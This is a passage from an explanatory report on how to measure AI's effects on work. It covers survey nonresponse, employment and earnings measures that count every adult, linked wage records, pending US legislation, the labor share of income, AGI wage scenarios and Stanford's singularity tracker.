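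British data show the same pattern, but only slightly. Among people in the labor force at their first interview in early 2025, about 4.0 percent of those who had dropped out of the survey a year later were unemployed at that first interview, compared with 3.6 percent of those who answered every time. People outside the labor force were the most likely to keep responding, probably because so many of them are retired. Their average doesn't show how likely a 35-year-old who has given up looking for work is to keep responding.

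Repeated interviews also change the results. The US survey interviews a household for four months in a row, leaves it alone for eight months and then interviews it for another four. In any month, the sample therefore contains eight groups of households, each at a different stage. Each group is meant to represent the whole country, so their unemployment rates should differ only by chance, but the rate is higher among people in their early interviews. This pattern is called rotation-group bias.

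Alan Krueger, Alexandre Mas and Xiaotong Niu found that this bias had grown considerably over time, with a jump after the 1994 redesign of the survey. Cai and Baker recount that the three thought nonresponse was a likely cause. If unemployed people drop out sooner, a larger share of those who remain for the later interviews will be employed. Krueger, Mas and Niu also found that the bias had grown only a little among households that answered all eight times, as one would expect if dropping out explains most of the growth.

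Some people may change their answers, for instance because they learn that saying they are looking for work leads to more questions. That would add to the false movement in and out of the labor force that Summers and Poterba found. Cai and Baker mention that some people counted as outside the labor force one month say the next month that they have been looking for work for five weeks or more, so they should have been counted as unemployed all along.

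Ori Heffetz and Daniel Reeves compared people who answered readily with people whom interviewers reached only after many calls or visits. Measured unemployment and participation differed between the two groups, which is evidence that nonresponse is not random. If people who never answer resemble those who are hard to reach, the difference also suggests a bias in the official figures. That resemblance is uncertain, though, because someone who answers on the seventh attempt has still agreed to answer. Losing a job could even make a person easier to reach, since people who work long hours are seldom at home.

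There is fairly good evidence that unemployed Americans are missing from surveys more often than employed ones. But none of these studies separates people whose work has disappeared for good from people who are between jobs or have just left college. It is therefore plausible, but not established, that displaced workers are less likely to answer. People who lose their income may have to move, and some may not want to discuss work with a stranger.

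Linked records could test whether people who lose a job are less likely to answer the survey. Researchers would start with every address the survey selected, including those where nobody answered, and use tax records to identify the people who lived there. Payroll records from the previous few years would show whose long-standing job had ended. Researchers could then compare those people's response rate with that of people of the same age, sex and area whose pay had continued. The British linkage comes close to this, but its findings so far concern employees in general rather than people who have lost a job. Payroll records also wouldn't cover graduates who have never been on a payroll, so researchers would need to add education records to find out whether they are missing from the survey.

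## Which measures keep every adult in the count?

A survey could reach every adult and still produce a misleading statistic if the statistic covers only people with jobs. Average pay is the most familiar example. In the imaginary town of 1,000 adults, suppose that the 60 people who lose their jobs earned $20,000 a year each, and that the other 540 workers earn $60,000:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
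| Total earnings | $33.6 million | $32.4 million |
| Average pay of workers | 33.6 million ÷ 600 = $56,000 | 32.4 million ÷ 540 = $60,000 |
| Earnings per adult | 33.6 million ÷ 1,000 = $33,600 | 32.4 million ÷ 1,000 = $32,400 |

Average pay rises by 7 percent, although nobody has had a raise. Earnings per adult, which include a zero for everyone without pay, fall by almost 4 percent. The two figures are connected:

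earnings per adult = employment-population ratio × average pay of workers

After the layoffs, 54% of adults are employed at an average of $60,000, so average earnings across all adults are 0.54 × $60,000 = $32,400. Average pay alone leaves out the share of adults who are employed, so it rises through a composition effect when low-paid people drop out of the average. If employers rehired all 60 people, average pay would drop back to $56,000, and wages would appear to be falling.

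Average pay also doesn't always move in the same direction when jobs are lost. If the 60 lost jobs had paid $60,000 each, average pay would have fallen by less than 1 percent, to about $55,600, while earnings per adult fell by 11 percent. Average pay might therefore rise in an economy where AI replaced junior clerks and fall slightly in one where it replaced well-paid programmers, and neither change would show how many people had stopped earning.

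In April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the United States economy, payroll employment fell by 20.5 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Losses were especially heavy in leisure and hospitality, where pay is low. Average hourly earnings rose by $1.34, or 4.7 percent, to $30.01, mostly because low-paid workers had dropped out of the average. The employment-population ratio fell from 60.0 to 51.3 percent. Multiplying the two changes gives 1.047 × (51.3 ÷ 60.0) = 0.90, so earnings per adult fell by roughly a tenth if working hours stayed the same.

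A slow change is easier to miss than the sudden job losses of April 2020. *Divergent Paths* (Bayer and Charles, 2018) found one by comparing the earnings of Black and white American men aged 25 to 54. It used census data, which cover prisons, and kept men without earnings in the sample. In 1970 the median Black man earned 59 percent as much as the median white man ($30,800 against $52,200, in 2014 dollars). By 2014 he earned 50 percent as much ($21,000 against $42,100). Among men with earnings, the gap hardly changed over those years.

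Between 1960 and 2010, the share without work rose from 18 to 38 percent among Black men and from 8 to 19 percent among white men. Bayer and Charles attribute 43 percent of the growth in this gap to imprisonment, 34 percent to men outside the labor force and only 22 percent to unemployment, even though unemployment was very high in 2010.

Men leaving work were only part of the reason for the wider earnings gap. The median Black man's earnings ranked at the 24th percentile of white men's earnings in 1940 and at the 27th after the Great Recession, so his rank barely moved. The main change after 1970 was that, among men of both races, earnings in the middle and at the bottom fell further behind those at the top.

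### Four measures with everyone in the denominator

At least four measures would keep people without work in view:

| Measure | Definition | Possible US source | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment among all residents | employed people ÷ all resident adults, including those in institutions | American Community Survey | most of a year |
| Paid hours per adult | paid hours worked in a week ÷ all resident adults | household survey, plus a count of people in institutions | a few weeks |
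| Earnings per adult | mean or median earnings of all resident adults, with zeros for people who earned nothing | wage and tax records | four months to two years |
| Cohort earnings share | members of a school-leaving or graduating class who earn more than a floor at a given age ÷ everyone in the class | education records joined to wage and tax records | as above, once the class reaches that age |

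Employment among all residents is the simplest of these measures. It works like the official employment-population ratio but keeps people in the count when they go to prison, which matters most for groups with high imprisonment rates. It needs no new survey because the Census Bureau's yearly American Community Survey, which Bayer and Charles used for their recent data, already includes people in institutions.

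Like the official ratio, it counts the translator with an hour of work a week as employed. It also doesn't count unpaid care as work. If a woman leaves an office job to look after her father, the ratio falls, though he depends on her as much as he would on a paid nurse. Leaving out her care is partly right for measuring economic relevance, since nobody pays her and she can't strike for better terms. But a fall in the ratio doesn't mean that people have become idle.

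### Paid hours per adult

If everyone with a job in the town works 40 hours a week, paid work averages 24 hours per adult. Laying off 60 people reduces the average to 21.6 hours, and so does keeping all 600 workers and cutting their week to 36 hours. The economy uses a tenth less human work in both cases, but the employment-population ratio falls to 54 percent with the layoffs and stays at 60 percent with the shorter week.

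Hours therefore fall when the translator loses commissions and when employers spread a shrinking amount of work among the same staff. The household survey records how many hours people worked in the reference week, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics could publish the measure every month. It would include self-employment, and also informal work if people mention it to the interviewer.

However, people also work less because they can afford to. Working hours in rich countries fell for much of the past century while pay rose. In data on hours, a four-day week that workers demanded would look the same as one that employers imposed for lack of work. Pay helps to distinguish the two, but few sources record both pay and hours. Beech (2026), in *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence*, a brief for the think tank Washington Center for Equitable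 Growth, points out that most federal sources on earnings don't record hours. When someone's earnings fall, these sources can't show whether the employer cut the hourly rate or the hours.

### Earnings with the zeros left in

Earnings per adult reflect how many people work, how long they work and what buyers pay for their work, so they are more informative than a headcount. However, the mean and the median can change in very different ways.

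A few high earners can prop up the mean. The town's layoffs remove $1.2 million of earnings, but if ten executives then each got a $120,000 raise, mean earnings per adult would return to $33,600. The raises would not change the median, which is the earnings of the person in the middle. Bayer and Charles rely on another advantage of the median, which is that it can be found without knowing exactly what a jobless man would have earned if he had worked. As long as he would have earned less than the median, replacing his zero with the right number would not change it.

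The median can also stay the same when many people lose work. In the town, the median adult earns $60,000 before and after the layoffs, because the people who lost their jobs were already in the lower half. If another 41 people lost their jobs, 501 of the 1,000 adults would have no earnings, and the median would fall from $60,000 to zero. Real earnings are spread more evenly, so the median would fall less abruptly, but a median for all adults is an awkward measure in a country where about 41 percent of them have no job in a given month. It is more useful for people aged 25 to 54, most of whom work. Publishing the share of adults with zero earnings next to the mean and median would take little extra work and would show whether a change came from lost jobs or lower pay.

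Emigration is a more serious problem, because it can reverse the result. The table below compares the original layoffs with a cut of one-tenth in everyone's hours and pay, and with a case where the 60 people who lose their jobs move abroad:

| | Start | 60 low-paid people lose their jobs | Hours and pay fall by a tenth | The 60 lose their jobs and emigrate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pay of workers | $56,000 | $60,000 | $50,400 | $60,000 |
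| Employment among all residents | 60.0 percent | 54.0 percent | 60.0 percent | 57.4 percent |
| Paid hours per adult | 24.0 | 21.6 | 21.6 | 23.0 |
| Mean earnings per adult | $33,600 | $32,400 | $30,240 | $34,468 |
| Median earnings per adult | $60,000 | $60,000 | $54,000 | $60,000 |

When the 60 people emigrate, mean earnings per adult rise because those who left earned less than the average resident. Measures that count every adult resident still leave out people who have emigrated. Any errors in the population estimates would also affect these measures.

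### Following whole classes from school

The surest way to prevent people from dropping out of the denominator is to fix it in advance. Take everyone who left school in a certain year, and ask what share of them earn more than some floor at ages 20, 22, 25 and 30:

cohort earnings share = members earning more than the floor at that age ÷ everyone in the original class

The earnings floor excludes people with only a few days of work. It might be $7,540 a year, the pay for 20 hours a week at the federal minimum wage of $7.25, and it would have to rise with prices so that inflation didn't lift people over it. If 62 percent of one class passed the floor at age 20 and only 55 percent of a class six years younger did at the same age, then 7 more people in every 100 had not got started in work. The people below the floor would include the graduate who never applied for a job.

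Some of those 7 might be at college, so the measure needs readings at several ages. Staying in education longer should lower the share at 20 but not at 30. Statisticians must wait seven years to see how people who leave school at 18 are doing at 25. The readings at the youngest ages come first but are the hardest to interpret. People who raise children full time or move abroad also fall below the floor unless other records show where they are. The measure can't detect when a 58-year-old typist loses a job, although statisticians could follow everyone born in a certain year through their fifties in the same way.

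Starting with everyone who leaves school is safer than starting with college graduates, and especially safer than starting with graduates in one subject. *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI* (Goldschlag, 2026), a report for the think tank Economic Innovation Group, cites a Gallup poll in which 42 percent of bachelor's degree students said AI had made them think a fair amount about their choice of major. If the most able future programmers switch to nursing, the computer science graduates of 2028 will differ from those of 2024 even before they apply for jobs.

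Part of this measure already exists in the Census Bureau's Post-Secondary Employment Outcomes program, which joins university records to earnings records. Its earnings tables have the same flaw as average pay because they leave out graduates who made less than a full-time minimum wage over the year, but separate tables count them. According to Goldschlag, coverage varies widely between states because the program depends on agreements with individual institutions. Researchers can also compare graduating classes by subject, as the Census Bureau working paper *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) does for majors with different AI exposure.

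England is further along. Its Department for Education links school, university, tax and benefit records, and publishes the share of each year's graduates who are in lasting work or further study one, three, five and ten years after graduating. The figures for a tax year come out about two years after it ends.

### How linked records would supply the measures

Surveys are too small for much of this measurement. Goldschlag considers the American household survey unsuitable for studying a group such as programmers aged 22 to 25. Linked records cover far more people and don't require anyone to answer questions.

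In the United States, nearly all employers report what they paid each employee to a state agency every quarter, because states need it to run unemployment insurance. States send the records to the Census Bureau, which uses Social Security numbers to join them into a national database called Longitudinal Employer-Household Dynamics. Researchers can follow a worker from one employer to the next, including through periods without pay. The Bureau uses the database to publish the Quarterly Workforce Indicators, which count jobs, hires and departures by industry, place, age and sex. The data come with a delay, which Beech puts at four to six months and Goldschlag puts at about nine months for the Quarterly Workforce Indicators.

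Payroll records omit people who earned nothing, so statisticians have to start with a separate list of people and look up each one in the records. This is fairly simple in Denmark and Norway, which have population registers that show who lives there. The United States has no such register and would need to assemble the list from school, Social Security and census records.

Anyone on the list without a matching pay record gets a zero, and some of those zeros will be wrong. Suppose a class of 100,000 school leavers has reached the age of 25:

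| Records used | People above the floor | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Employers' wage records | 70,000 of 100,000 | 70.0 percent |
| Adding tax records of contractors and the self-employed | 76,000 of 100,000 | 76.0 percent |
| Removing 2,000 people who have moved abroad | 76,000 of 98,000 | 77.6 percent |

The errors would matter less if they stayed constant, but they probably wouldn't. If employers turned 4,000 of these employees into contractors, the share in the wage records would fall from 70 to 66 percent without anyone losing work. Beech reports that contractors and platform workers make up a growing part of the workforce. Tax data include the forms on which businesses report payments to contractors, but take one to two years to become ready for research. Wage records are available sooner, but a measure based on them couldn't distinguish lost work from a change in employment contracts.

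Unreported cash jobs appear in neither source, and people without a valid Social Security number are hard to match. Wage records also show the employer's industry but usually not the worker's occupation or hours, so a company that replaced its typists with electricians would look unchanged in these records if the pay was similar.

The law is also an obstacle. Equitable Growth's *Executive actions to modernize federal data collection*, written during the Biden administration, called for changing the tax code so that the Bureau of Labor Statistics could use a limited amount of federal tax data. There are good reasons for such restrictions. A file that joined everyone's earnings, benefits, education and prison records would include people who had refused to answer surveys, and they could be seriously harmed if the data leaked or was used for another purpose. Statistical agencies would have to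 show that they could protect the file, for instance by removing names and letting researchers use it only inside secure facilities.

### Proposals for better federal data

Goldschlag makes eleven recommendations, and three of them would help directly with the measures described here.

One measure would add occupation to the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. The Census Bureau could take it from the job titles people write on their tax returns, or states could require employers to report it, as Washington state has begun to do. Quarterly data on millions of workers would then show which occupations were hiring less or losing people. The data would not show what happened to people who left and never reappeared, unless the Bureau also published how many of the people leaving each occupation had no earnings a year later. They would also miss people who have never worked, because those people have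 no occupation to record.

Goldschlag also proposes to join these data to the National Directory of New Hires. Employers must report each new hire within 20 days, and states pass the reports on at least twice a month, so the directory shows new jobs much sooner than quarterly wage records do. It also contains unemployment insurance claims. If statisticians could match it to lists of school leavers, they could see within weeks whether fewer members of a class were finding a first job. The third recommendation is to expand the university program to more institutions and speed it up.

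Most of the other recommendations concern how businesses and workers use AI. They include asking firms about AI every year, linking their answers to employment records, and sharing usage data between AI companies and statistical agencies. Such data would help explain a fall in employment once someone had found it, but wouldn't keep people in the count after they stopped working.

Goldschlag would also ask businesses in the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, a monthly survey of hiring, quits and layoffs, whether they use AI and perhaps how many hires and departures resulted from it. He expects the answers to get worse over time, because a firm that has used AI for years can hardly say what it would have done without AI. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) gives that survey a lower priority. Only about 7,000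 to 8,000 businesses complete it each month, and the foundation would rather have states add occupation, hours and workplace to the wage records that nearly every employer already files. Goldschlag and the foundation both consider wage records the better source for data on occupations.

The case for better wage records seems stronger, at least for detecting a loss of work, because they don't depend on employers knowing or admitting that AI was the cause. Their drawback is that each state can design them differently. Brookings' *States are innovating on labor market data the feds could too* warns that the growing patchwork of rules could burden employers who operate in several states and reduce data quality, and suggests federal standards.

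Equitable Growth's first contribution in 2026 was Beech's brief, which identifies gaps in federal data and leaves specific recommendations to two later briefs. Beech concludes that existing federal data can't yet show conclusively whether AI is changing the labor market. The Census Bureau asks firms about AI in two surveys but doesn't link the answers to its own employment records. Equitable Growth's *An economic statistical agenda for the next presidential administration and U.S. Congress*, published in November, calls for rescuing the statistical system as well as developing new measures. The rescue may have to come first, since the Economic Policy Institute's *Consequences of austerity* argues that funding cuts are already undermining the Bureau of Labor Statistics' ability to provide reliable information.

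### What Congress and the agencies have done

Several bills would expand the data, but none of those described here had become law by the latest available records:

| Bill | What it would do | Latest recorded step |
|---|---|---|
| AI Workforce PREPARE Act | add questions about AI at work to federal surveys | Senate subcommittee hearing, July 2026 |
| AWARE Act (H.R. 9381) | make the Bureau of Labor Statistics collect and report data on AI at work | House committee approval, June 2026 |
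| S. 4742 | authorize labor market data collection and improve measurement of AI's effects on workers | referred to a Senate committee, June 2026 |

Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and John Hickenlooper, a Democrat, sponsor the PREPARE Act. According to a news report republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), experts told the July hearing that AI's biggest effect may be to change people's tasks rather than cause mass unemployment. The U.S. Senate's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act* also covers ways to give researchers secure access to individual records at the Census Bureau, the Bureau of Labor Statistics and other agencies. That access could matter more for the all-adult measures than the new survey questions, because researchers could build the measures themselves.

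The AWARE Act has advanced furthest. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H. R. 9381* (2026) is dated June 22, and the House Education and Workforce Committee approved the bill three days later by 19 votes to 14, with only one Democrat in favor. *Newly Introduced Bill Would Expand Data Collection on AI Job Impacts*, from the CHRO Association, an organization of human resources executives, reports that the data would cover AI's effects on hiring, vacancies, employment, wages, hours and contracting. Collection would start within 18 months of the bill becoming law. In August, Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, still listed the committee vote as the latest action. FastDemocracy's *S 4742* (2026) lists no action on that bill after its introduction on June 10. Bills that haven't passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse.

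Congress has had more effect through the budget. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, lawmakers attached a directive to the 2026 federal budget calling on the Bureau of Labor Statistics to track AI's effects, including job loss and displacement. In the spring, nine senators from both parties wrote to the agencies to press for better data. A House draft for the 2027 budget recommends that the Department of Labor develop common standards for states that add occupation and other details to their wage records. This step is modest, but it comes closest to the linked records that the all-adult measures need.

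The Department of Labor has also announced an AI Workforce Research Hub to publish regular analysis with the statistical agencies. In August 2026, Beech still described the hub as a plan. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), released the same month, groups occupations by their exposure to AI, and researchers can combine these categories with employment data. Because the categories apply to occupations, they are of little use for people without an occupation.

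The new National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, a federal survey due to start in 2027, will interview the same group of young Americans repeatedly, probably for decades, whether or not they ever find work. The foundation has proposed questions for it, mostly on how respondents use AI and how they expect AI to affect their job prospects. The survey will cover far fewer people than the wage records, and some participants will drop out, but interviewers can ask a 25-year-old with no earnings what she is doing and whether she wants a job.

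## What does labor's share of national income show?

The labor share is the part of national income paid for human work:

labor share = (pay and benefits of employees + the part of self-employment income earned by working) ÷ total income

Its denominator is income, so nobody has to find or interview the people who have stopped working. If a clerk loses her job to software, her pay leaves the numerator whether she then looks for work, goes back to college, ends up in prison or emigrates. The income from whatever replaced her stays in the denominator. (The labor share also equals earnings per adult divided by output per adult, so mistakes in the population estimates cancel out.)

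Labor's share of national income tracks economic relevance more closely than any headcount does. In a competitive market, firms hire until the last hour of work adds as much to output as it costs, so if workers receive 60 percent of income, 1 percent less work lowers output by about 0.6 percent. In Restrepo's model, labor's share falls from 50 to 1 percent while everyone keeps their job.

### The choices behind the number

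National accounts don't divide income neatly into labor and capital. Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, goes through the decisions that economists have to make. His figures for the United States in 2019, in billions of dollars, show how much depends on them:

| What counts as total income | Employees' pay ÷ total income | Labor share |
|---|---|---|
| All of GDP | 11,448 ÷ 21,521 | 53.2 percent |
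| GDP without taxes on production (less subsidies) | 11,448 ÷ 20,041 | 57.1 percent |
| The same, without self-employment income | 11,448 ÷ 18,487 | 61.9 percent |
| The same, without depreciation | 11,448 ÷ 15,007 | 76.3 percent |

Taxes on production, such as sales taxes and import duties, go to neither workers nor owners. Leaving them out of national income has the same effect as dividing them between workers and owners in the same proportion as other income. If they are included, higher import duties lower the labor share even though firms need just as many people.

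Self-employment income combines earnings from labor and capital. A driver who owns his car earns money for both his time and the use of the car, but the tax authorities see only the total. Suppose he clears $40,000 in 2,000 hours. One method assigns him the hourly wage of employed drivers. At $25 an hour, his labor income would be $50,000, more than he made. Another method applies the labor share of firms that employ drivers. If that is 70 percent, his labor income is $28,000. Karabarbounis prefers the second method, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics uses the first for its official series. This could matter for measuring the effects of AI. If clients halve a freelance translator's hourly pay and she works as long as before, the Bureau still credits her with an employee's hourly pay. Her loss then reduces total income but not measured labor income, which raises labor's measured share.

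Depreciation is the wear and obsolescence of equipment. A firm with output of 100, wages of 60 and depreciation of 10 has a gross labor share of 60 percent. Its net labor share, which subtracts depreciation from output, is 67 percent. If the firm switches to computers that wear out faster, and output and depreciation both rise by 10, the gross share drops to 55 percent and the net share stays at 67. Karabarbounis still favors the gross share because depreciation uses up real resources and statisticians can only estimate it. But he notes that the shift toward software and computers mechanically lowers the gross share.

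Housing income goes almost entirely to owners, so higher rents lower the share. When government replaces workers, the share falls too little, because national accounts assume that government earns no profit and value its output at cost. If an agency has a wage bill of 80 and depreciation of 20, and cheap software lets it dismiss half its staff, its recorded output falls to 60 and its labor share falls from 80 to 67 percent. A private firm that did the same and kept its sales would see its share fall to 40 percent. The Bureau's series avoids both problems by leaving out government and owner-occupied housing, but it therefore covers only about three-quarters of GDP and can't show civil servants losing work.

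### How far has the share fallen?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share at 52.7 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. According to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), the share had stayed roughly between 60 and 65 percent from the Second World War until early this century.

Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports a lower figure, from the Commerce Department. It is employees' pay and benefits divided by the income of the whole economy. By this measure, 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half. The measure is essentially the one in the first row of the 2019 table. It counts everything a freelancer earns as capital income, which Karabarbounis considers the least satisfactory option.

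He builds six series of his own to see how much of the long decline survives a change of method. These are their trends in percentage points:

| Series | Change, 1946–2022 | Change per decade, 1996–2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed have the same labor share as the rest of the economy | −6.5 | −1.8 |
| Self-employed earn the same wage as employees | −9.3 | −2.3 |
| Without housing | −4.5 | −2.0 |
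| Without government | −8.4 | −2.0 |
| With an estimated return on government property | −5.1 | −2.3 |
| Corporations only | −7.2 | −3.3 |

The official method is closest to the second row, which has the largest postwar decline, so perhaps a third of the official decline comes from how the Bureau treats the self-employed. The rest looks real, since all six series fall and they differ least over recent decades. The share also fell in 16 of 20 American industries and in 13 of the world's 16 largest economies. As Karabarbounis argues, so many countries are unlikely to have had the same measurement problem at once. Most of the decline happened well before today's AI, however, so a low share in 2026 is not by itself evidence about AI.

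Some economists would go further and subtract investment from income. If output is 100, wages are 60 and firms invest 20 of the other 40, the labor share is then 60 ÷ 80, or 75 percent. Karabarbounis objects that this number depends on what firms do with their profits. If they invested 10 and paid out the rest as dividends, the labor share would be 67 percent, even though nothing about how goods are produced had changed.

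A real decline in labor's share doesn't have to mean that production depends less on people. A firm that spends 66 on labor and 34 on capital and sells its output for 100 has a labor share of 66 percent. If it gains enough market power to charge 110, its labor share falls to 60 percent, even though the same staff do the same work. In 2014, Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman attributed around half of the global decline to higher markups and half to cheaper capital goods. Karabarbounis now thinks the most plausible causes are technological, but says there is no strong consensus.

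The spring of 2026 is a good example of the problem. The labor share fell from 53.7 percent in the first quarter (Quartz, 2026) to 52.8 percent in the second, a large drop for three months. But the labor share is also the labor cost of a unit of output divided by its price, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that business prices rose at an annual rate of 7.4 percent in the second quarter, while unit labor costs rose at 1.2 percent. That gap accounts for almost the whole drop. Hours worked rose slightly during the same quarter. The third quarter looked more like automation, with output growing at an annual rate of 4.9 percent and no increase in hours, yet the share fell by only a tenth of a point.

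Revisions are another reason not to read much into one quarter. The Bureau first published the first-quarter share as 54.1 percent (Indeed Hiring Lab, 2026), then lowered it by 0.4 percentage points within weeks.

### What the share misses in the town

Suppose that the imaginary town of 1,000 adults produces $56 million a year, of which its 600 workers earn $33.6 million. Software then replaces the 60 people who earned $20,000 each, and output rises to $60 million. Later, ten top employees negotiate raises of $360,000 each, which come out of profits:

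| | Before | After the job losses | After the raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | $56.0 million | $60.0 million | $60.0 million |
| Wages | $33.6 million | $32.4 million | $36.0 million |
| Profits and other capital income | $22.4 million | $27.6 million | $24.0 million |
| Labor share | 60 percent | 54 percent | 60 percent |
| Adults with earnings | 600 | 540 | 540 |

The labor share is back where it started, even though 60 people have lost all their earnings. This could happen in real accounts, because the official American measure of pay includes bonuses and exercised stock options. A few thousand very highly paid AI engineers could offset the lost wages of many clerks.

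The share can also fall when nobody has lost anything. If output had risen to $60 million and wages had stayed at $33.6 million, the share would still have fallen from 60 to 56 percent. Most of the fall from 60 to 54 percent comes from the extra output. With output still at $56 million, the job losses alone would have lowered the share only to 57.9 percent.

### When would the share collapse?

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models what happens to wages as AI approaches artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as the ability to perform every task that humans can. It breaks work into very small tasks and ranks them by complexity, roughly the amount of computing a machine needs to do them. Teaching economics, for instance, includes planning a lecture, preparing slides and reading the expressions on students' faces. In the model, machines can do every task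 below a certain level of complexity, and that level rises over time.

As long as people are scarce relative to the tasks that only they can do, output is

Y = A × [K^((σ−1)/σ) × Φ^(1/σ) + L^((σ−1)/σ) × (1 − Φ)^(1/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is capital, L is labor, A is productivity and Φ is the fraction of tasks that machines can do. The elasticity σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. It is below 1, so the tasks are complements, like cooking and serving in a restaurant. Once Φ reaches K ÷ (K + L), too few tasks that only people can do are left to keep everyone busy. Some people then work alongside machines on tasks that machines can do, and earn only what the machines earn. Output becomes A × (K + L), the same form as in Restrepo's model.

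Korinek and Suh give an example with ten times as much capital as labor and σ = 0.2. Setting A to 1, their formula gives these values:

| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Total wages | Labor share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100 percent |
| 80 percent | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91 percent |
| 83 percent | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78 percent |
| 85 percent | 9.5 | 6.0 | 63 percent |
| 90 percent | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14 percent |
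| 91 percent | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 percent |

No real economy has a labor share near 100 percent, so only the shape of the share's path is informative. The share starts to fall before wages do, so it would give an earlier warning. By the time wages peak, when machines can do about 82 percent of tasks, it has already fallen about 16 points. But it is still at 91 percent when machines can do four-fifths of all tasks. In such an economy, a stable labor share would be poor evidence that automation was still limited.

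Labor's share declines much more smoothly if capital and labor are equal and σ is 0.5. It is 90 percent when machines can do a quarter of tasks and 50 percent when they can do half. This case also shows why the share measures dependence on human work only for small changes in the amount of labor. With half of tasks automated, workers receive half of income, but if 99 percent of them left, output would fall by 98 percent because hardly anyone would remain to do the other half.

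These examples hold capital fixed. In reality automation makes capital more profitable, people invest more, and labor becomes scarcer again, which raises wages. Korinek and Suh simulate this race between automation and investment in four scenarios:

| Scenario | Complexity of human tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | no upper limit | output and wages rise at about the pace of the past century |
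| Baseline AGI | limited, with full automation in 20 years | much faster growth, but wages collapse as full automation approaches |
| Aggressive AGI | limited, with full automation in 5 years | the same, sooner |
| Bout of automation | many tasks automated quickly, but a long tail remains | wages collapse, then recover once investment catches up |

*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the scenarios, gives a growth rate of 18 percent a year for baseline AGI once growth stabilizes. Capital would double about every four years while each worker's wage stayed the same, so the labor share would halve about as often.

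Early on, the labor share could hardly show whether human work will keep its value or is about to lose it. Suppose the fraction of tasks left to people shrinks by 5 percent a year in one economy and by 5 percentage points a year in another. After one year, both have 95 percent left. After five years, the first has 77 percent and the second has 75. After twenty years, the first has 36 percent and the second has none. Even a collapse in the labor share would not prove that human work had lost its value for good, since wages recover in the fourth scenario.

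The central question is therefore whether human tasks have an upper limit. Korinek and Suh argue that they do because the human brain has finite computing power. Economists often reply that technology keeps creating new jobs, but Korinek and Suh answer that new jobs recombine old small tasks. Prompt engineering, for example, consists of deciding what one wants, writing a request, and reading and judging the result, all of which people did long before AI. This answer is strong if machines can do each small task equally well however the tasks are combined. However, societies may reserve some work for people, such as judging and priesthood, and in Korinek and Suh's model, enough reserved work could keep wages growing.

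Even with no limit on task complexity, wages in Korinek and Suh's model eventually collapse if too few complex tasks remain. Nottingham, in *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?*, credits the economist Phil Trammell with the objection that high wages are themselves a reason to automate. In the model, automation advances at a fixed speed whatever people earn, which probably makes the business-as-usual scenario too optimistic.

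They also consider a version in which workers have different skills, and a shrinking group of "superstar" workers earns ever more while automation devalues most people's work. This is the national equivalent of the town's third column, and the labor share could look healthy for quite a while.

### Stanford's tracker

The economist William Nordhaus asked in 2021 how one would know that an economy was approaching a "singularity", a point after which AI makes growth accelerate rapidly. He proposed six tests and concluded that no singularity was near. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) turns this idea into a regularly updated set of indicators:

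| Nordhaus's test | Does Stanford use it? |
|---|---|
| Productivity growth rises | yes |
| Capital's share of income rises | yes |
| The share of information capital, such as computers and software, rises | yes |
| Capital easily replaces labor | no, because timely and consistent estimates are hard to maintain |
| Capital grows faster than output | no, because full automation might eventually have the opposite effect |
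| More productivity growth escapes the official accounts | no, for lack of regular data |

The lab added output growth, real interest rates, energy use and a measure that follows spending down the supply chain, for a total of 12 indicators. It included interest rates because people who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save. For each indicator, researchers fit a trend to data up to 2019, simulate the range of values they would expect without a transformation, and compare recent data with that range. A value at or above the 95th percentile is "strong" evidence, one from the 80th to the 95th is "mild", and one at or below the 20th is "contradictory".

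The reading of July 1, 2026 was:

| Evidence | Indicators |
|---|---|
| Strong | capital share; software and research as a share of private business assets |
| Mild | real interest rates; computers and similar equipment as a share of business equipment; software as a share of software and research; electricity generation |
| Neutral | output growth; two measures of productivity growth; two supply-chain measures; energy consumption |
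| Contradictory | none |

The lab sees "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". If nothing had changed, chance alone would put about 2.4 of the 12 indicators in the mild or strong groups. Six were in those groups, but three of the six concern computers and software and may well move together, which would weaken the evidence of change.

The "strong" reading for the capital share, which rises as the labor share falls, is weaker evidence than the label suggests. The simulations hold each trend flat after 2010, so an indicator can reach "strong" just by continuing to rise as it did before. The lab chose this deliberately because it regards a persistent trend as evidence too. But the median of Karabarbounis's six labor share series fell by 2.2 points a decade between 1996 and 2022. At that pace, the capital share would be 3.5 points above its 2010 level by 2026 even if AI had no effect.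 The lab itself notes that the capital share is continuing its historical upward trend.

The supply-chain measure is more specific to human work. For example, the maker of a $100 phone might pay $20 in wages, keep $10 as profit and spend $70 on parts. If the parts makers and all the suppliers behind them pay $30 of that $70 in wages and keep $40 as profit, capital's share is $50, or 50 percent. A share of 100 percent would mean that machines were making machines with no paid human work at any stage. For electronics, the share is flat or falling slightly, which is fairly good evidence that people are not yet disappearing from the production of computers.

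The tracker is meant to detect explosive growth. If AI slowly replaced people in an economy growing at 2 percent a year, output and energy use could stay in the neutral group, and probably only the capital shares would change.

### What national accounts miss about AI

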